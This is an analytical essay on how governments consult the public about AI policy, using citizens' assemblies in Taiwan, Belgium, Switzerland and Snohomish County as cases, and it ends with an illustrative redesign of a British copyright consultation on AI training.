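Governments can use an open call to collect arguments, but they need a representative panel to measure public opinion. Britain used both when it consulted on children's online safety. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology warned that the number of campaign emails reflects how many people the organisers can reach, and that only the panel results could support conclusions about the whole country. Ministers still quoted figures from the open call. A government could prevent this by promising in advance to publish the panel results first and to use only those results when it claims public support.

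A panel gives officials a number they can use and gives a losing campaign some evidence that it was in a minority. It works less well on technical questions, because far fewer people have a settled view on, say, extended collective licensing than on the age at which children should join social media. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in French-speaking Switzerland in which 53% of respondents said they were not very or not at all familiar with AI, and 27% did not know who should be mainly responsible for governing it.

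### Publishing replies and answering arguments

Aaronson and Moreno recommend that governments hold regular online town halls on AI and respond to what people say. A practical way to respond is to publish a list of every distinct argument, with the evidence for it, the official answer and any change to the draft. Officials then have to settle each point before they finish the rule, and a losing group can check whether officials understood its case.

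Officials can still answer an argument and change nothing, as American agencies often do. It would help if someone outside the policy team listed the arguments, and if the people who made them could correct the summaries before officials replied.

### Fixing who decides, by when and what happens otherwise

British Columbia shows how a decision rule can work. In 2004, the Canadian province asked 160 citizens to recommend a voting system. Before they did, the government arranged a referendum on the recommendation and set a 60% threshold for approval. In 2005, 57.7% of voters supported the proposed system, so the province kept the old one.

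Everyone understood what the result meant, but a majority had voted for a change and not got it. The government held a second referendum in 2009, in which support fell to 39%. A rule fixed in advance produced a decision both times, but the case for change weakened only after the second, much clearer defeat.

The fallback if nobody agrees matters as much as the date. The people drafting the EU's code for general-purpose AI knew that the European Commission could write its own rules if they failed. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner (1989) used the term "penalty default" for a fallback rule that parties would rather avoid. Such a rule gives them a reason to bargain and to reveal what they know. Choosing one is difficult because both sides will lobby over it as hard as they would over the final rule.

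### How a mini-public works

In a mini-public, a small group of citizens chosen by lot studies a question, discusses it and makes recommendations. Supporters hope the group will be as diverse as a representative panel but better informed than such panels usually are.

The Swiss assembly of November 2025 shows how participants can be selected. The EPFL AI Center, at a technical university in Lausanne, ran it with the University of Geneva. The national statistics office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the people who received letters, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 offered to attend for four days. The organisers then held a lottery weighted in favour of groups with few volunteers and ended up with 40 participants.

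The lottery corrected only part of the bias among volunteers. People with higher education made up 44% of those who answered the questionnaire, 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the final group. People who placed themselves on the right, at 8 or above on a political scale from 0 to 10, made up 11%, 7% and 8% of the same three groups. Nobody could correct for differences the questionnaire did not measure, such as how interested people already were in politics.

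Participants usually spend the first sessions hearing from experts and questioning them. They then discuss the subject in small groups with a facilitator, draft proposals and vote. The Swiss group produced 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and stronger copyright protection.

| Mini-public | Selection | Time | Result | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, March 2024 | 200,000 text messages, 447 participants | One afternoon | Advice on four questions | Talks with AI companies; a fraud law passed later that year |
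| Belgium, February–April 2024 | 60 participants | Three weekends | Nine key messages | Presented to political decision-makers |
| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | 7,000 letters, 40 participants | Four days | 20 proposals | None required, since universities ran it |
| Snohomish County, US, spring 2026 | 15,000 letters, 40 selected, 29 participants | Three weekends | 35 recommendations | County council recognised the work |

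### Taiwan's assembly and the fraud law

People credit Taiwan's AI assembly with changing the law more often than any other AI assembly. On 23 March 2024, 447 people met online to discuss how large platforms should use AI to protect the integrity of information. They worked in 44 groups, 12 of them consisting of people who worked with digital technology. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which helped run the event, lists the four questions they discussed. The first was whether to strengthen platforms' self-regulation or government supervision.

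*"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, reports that participants disagreed about self-regulation. They recommended heavy fines for abuse of AI and wanted to suspend AI systems that undermined information integrity until the systems were reviewed and improved. When the ministry discussed the results with international AI companies on 17 April, the companies responded positively to the idea of submitting their models for official evaluation.

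Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, makes much stronger claims. Tang says that more than 85% of participants were happy with a bundle of three ideas and the rest could live with it, "so, it became law" within two months. Citing official sources, Tang adds that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% during 2025.

The timing only partly supports this account. Parliament passed the fraud law in July 2024, nearly four months after the assembly. However, none of the four questions mentioned fraud or advertising, and the ministry linked the event to a draft law that the cabinet had already proposed. Yu (2024), in *Taiwan Counters FIMI*, a study of responses to foreign disinformation, dates the government's shift towards fighting fraud to 2022. The assembly probably did not cause the law, though it may have strengthened support for it or influenced some details.

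The law requires advertising platforms to label advertisements and name who published and paid for them (Winkler Partners, *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*). By September 2024 the ministry had designated four foreign platforms that had to comply (Baker McKenzie, *Taiwan*). If scams fell as much as Tang says, these duties explain the drop more directly than the assembly does.

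### Belgium's panel without a decision to make

Belgium's foreign ministry held a citizen panel on AI while the country chaired meetings of EU ministers. The first session took place two months after EU negotiators had agreed the AI Act. The organisers asked 60 Belgians for a general vision of AI. *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, by Missions Publiques, the consultancy that helped to run the panel, says members "did not produce a list of recommendations".

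Perle Petit and Alvaro Oleart, who attended all three weekends, argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) that the panel lent public approval to policies that large technology companies had already influenced. Members received no initial briefing on what AI is. More than 40 experts took part, but critical groups working on digital rights and labour were absent. The organisers also changed the choice of experts for the last session because they thought members had become too negative about AI.

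Members did criticise existing policy. An announcement carried by the Press Club in Brussels reported that EU policy did not sufficiently reflect their concerns about deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment. However, the organisers had not asked any official to respond. The results went to decision-makers and companies on 25 May 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024), but they took the form of a nine-part vision, which gave ministers no specific proposal to adopt or refuse.

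### Snohomish County's narrower question

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, asked residents how its own government should use AI. The county council could act on the answers itself. The council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to use an assembly. The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026) reported that councillors would be expected to say which proposals they would and would not adopt, and why.

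The 29 participants received $500 each, a total of $14,500. Five foundations supported the project, according to Barrett and Greene. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that recommendations needed 80% support to pass. The 35 that passed included telling residents when they are dealing with AI and creating an independent oversight board.

The threshold gave councillors proposals with broad support, but a single vote could decide whether a proposal passed. A recommendation against using AI to replace whole departments got 79% support. If all 29 people voted, that was 23 votes, one fewer than it needed to pass.

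Some participants found the question too narrow. Jessica Rhodes, who works in a primary school, told KNKX that facilitators had dismissed concerns about the environmental effects of data centres. She and others wrote their own recommendations, which the organisers eventually added as an appendix. Participants also complained that no county staff spoke to them. The county said their absence protected the assembly's independence, but it also meant that participants did not hear from the people who knew how the existing tools worked.

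The council recognised the assembly's work in July 2026 (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). The council's answer to each recommendation matters more, because recognising the work does not mean adopting what it recommends.

### Governments pick the proposals they like

Joan Font and colleagues, in *Cherry-Picking Participation* (2018), tracked 571 proposals that citizens made to local governments in Spain. Governments were less likely to carry out a proposal if it was expensive, challenged existing policy or had little support inside the local authority. Proposals from better-designed processes were more likely to be carried out, but a proposal's content mattered more.

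Petit and Oleart also observed a larger consultation, a 2023 European Commission panel on virtual worlds whose 150 members made 23 recommendations. In its later policy paper, the Commission likewise used the recommendations mainly where they supported its own arguments.

A high acceptance rate can therefore be misleading. In October 2026 the British government accepted all 44 recommendations of a commission on AI in healthcare (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026). The commission may have been persuasive, or it may have recommended things ministers already wanted. A better measure is how often a government adopts proposals it previously opposed.

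Ignoring a mini-public can be worse than never holding one. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere tested this in *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023), an online experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. Political support was higher than when politicians decided alone if the government adopted all of the mini-public's recommendations, and lower if it adopted none.

French President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. The convention cost more than €5 million. At their last meeting, members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had used their work.

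Getting the wider public to accept the result is a separate problem, since most people did not take part. A randomly selected group of 40 has about a 13% chance of including nobody from an occupation that makes up 5% of the population. Even if a few illustrators take part, other illustrators have not chosen them as representatives. Mini-publics suit questions about values, such as who should bear a burden, but they cannot negotiate a royalty rate on behalf of an industry.

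### A redesigned copyright consultation

Suppose the British government reopened the dispute over AI training in 2027 and wanted an answer by the end of 2028. The thresholds and dates below are illustrative.

**Questions.** Officials would ask four:

1. What must a developer disclose about training data before it sells a model in Britain?
2. Should researchers get a wider exception?
3. Should commercial training in Britain require individual licences, a collective licence or only respect for opt-outs?
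4. How should money reach creators who are too small to negotiate?

Ministers would decide the first question early, because disclosure would provide evidence for the others. They would decide the other three together, because a wider exception might be acceptable if it came with payment. Digital replicas would have a separate timetable.

On disclosure, officials could include an idea that Viscount Colville put to Kendall in January. Developers would give a public body their full list of training data in confidence, and right holders could ask whether their work was on it. This might satisfy photographers without revealing trade secrets. Kendall answered that Ofcom had enough to do, so officials would also have to say who would run the scheme and what it would cost.

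Anyone could reply to the open call. Officials would also survey a representative panel of adults, a random sample of creators and a random sample of AI companies, and report each group's answers separately. Six negotiators for creators and six for AI companies would try to agree on licensing terms. Some places would be reserved for freelancers and small developers, who would be paid to take part.

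A mini-public of 100 people would meet for four weekends to consider who should carry the burden when a developer cannot find a work's owner. It would probably cost around as much as Climate Assembly UK, which had a budget of £520,000 for 108 members meeting over six weekends in 2020.

**Evidence.** Creators had predicted that hardly any of them would manage to opt out, and developers had feared that nearly all of them would. A trial could test both predictions. Officials would recruit 1,000 creators at random from the membership lists of collecting societies. Half would get a tool that protects their websites, and half a register of individual works. Suppose the results were:

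| | Website tool | Register of works |
|---|---|---|
| Creators in the trial | 500 | 500 |
| Wanted to opt out | 400 | 400 |
| Succeeded within eight weeks | 120 | 280 |
| Success rate among those who wanted to | 30% | 70% |
| Share of all creators who left | 24% | 56% |

The website tool would leave developers with much more material, but only because most creators who wanted to opt out would have failed to do so. The register would work better for creators and make the copyright exception less useful to developers. Although a trial would not resolve that conflict, it would give both sides the same numbers to argue about. The trial would miss creators who don't belong to a collecting society, and people might behave differently once they were offered payment.

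Evidence on prices could come from the Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace for licensing material held by public institutions. In January 2026 officials told the Lords committee that they were about to start a 12-month pilot to test whether AI companies would pay for this material.

**Timetable.**

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| By June 2027 | Parliament passes an Act that names the responsible minister, the deadline and the default |
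| July–October 2027 | Open call, surveys and opt-out trial |
| November 2027 | Government publishes the replies, a list of arguments and the trial results, and decides on disclosure |
| January–March 2028 | Mini-public meets and industries negotiate |
| April–June 2028 | Government publishes draft regulations, answers the mini-public and takes comments |
| October 2028 | Minister presents final regulations |
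| 1 January 2029 | Default takes effect unless Parliament has approved the regulations |

Under the decision rule, the minister would drop the opt-out exception if fewer than two-thirds of the creators who wanted to opt out could do so. If the negotiators agreed on terms, the minister would adopt them or tell Parliament why not. If they disagreed, the minister would choose among the remaining options and answer each main argument against the choice.

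Without a decision, two default rules would take effect. Developers would have to disclose individual works in the training data of any model sold in Britain. Creators would come under a collective licence unless they opted out, and the Copyright Tribunal, which already settles some licensing disputes, would set the licence's price. Many developers would dislike the disclosure rule, and many creators would dislike the licence.

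Such a default could help the publisher and the AI company in the earlier example, which each valued winning at 8 and refused a compromise worth 5. Suppose the default is worth 4 to each. If neither expects Parliament to change it, both should accept the compromise. But if each side sees a chance *q* that a future government will replace the default with the rule that side wants, refusing is worth 8*q* + 4(1 − *q*). That exceeds 5 when *q* is above one quarter, so the default leads to a compromise only if both sides think it is likely to last.

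### What the redesign would and would not remove

The redesign would deal with several obstacles from the first consultation. One minister would be responsible for the question and have the power to decide it. Ministers could no longer extend the delay by doing nothing. Officials would know whether an opt-out worked before they recommended one, and disclosure could go ahead without agreement on payment.

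Getting the first Act through Parliament would be the hardest step. Peers might reasonably object to letting a minister change copyright by regulation, and both industries would fight over the default. The redesign therefore moves part of the conflict to the beginning, and ministers who wanted to avoid that conflict could still refuse to begin the process.

Creators and developers would still disagree about payment, and some creators would refuse at any price. Large publishers might prefer individual deals that leave freelancers with nothing, while collecting societies would earn fees from a collective licence. A government that wants data centres would still have a reason to favour the companies that might build them.

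Large developers could also continue to train abroad, and they could escape the disclosure rule by withdrawing their models from Britain.
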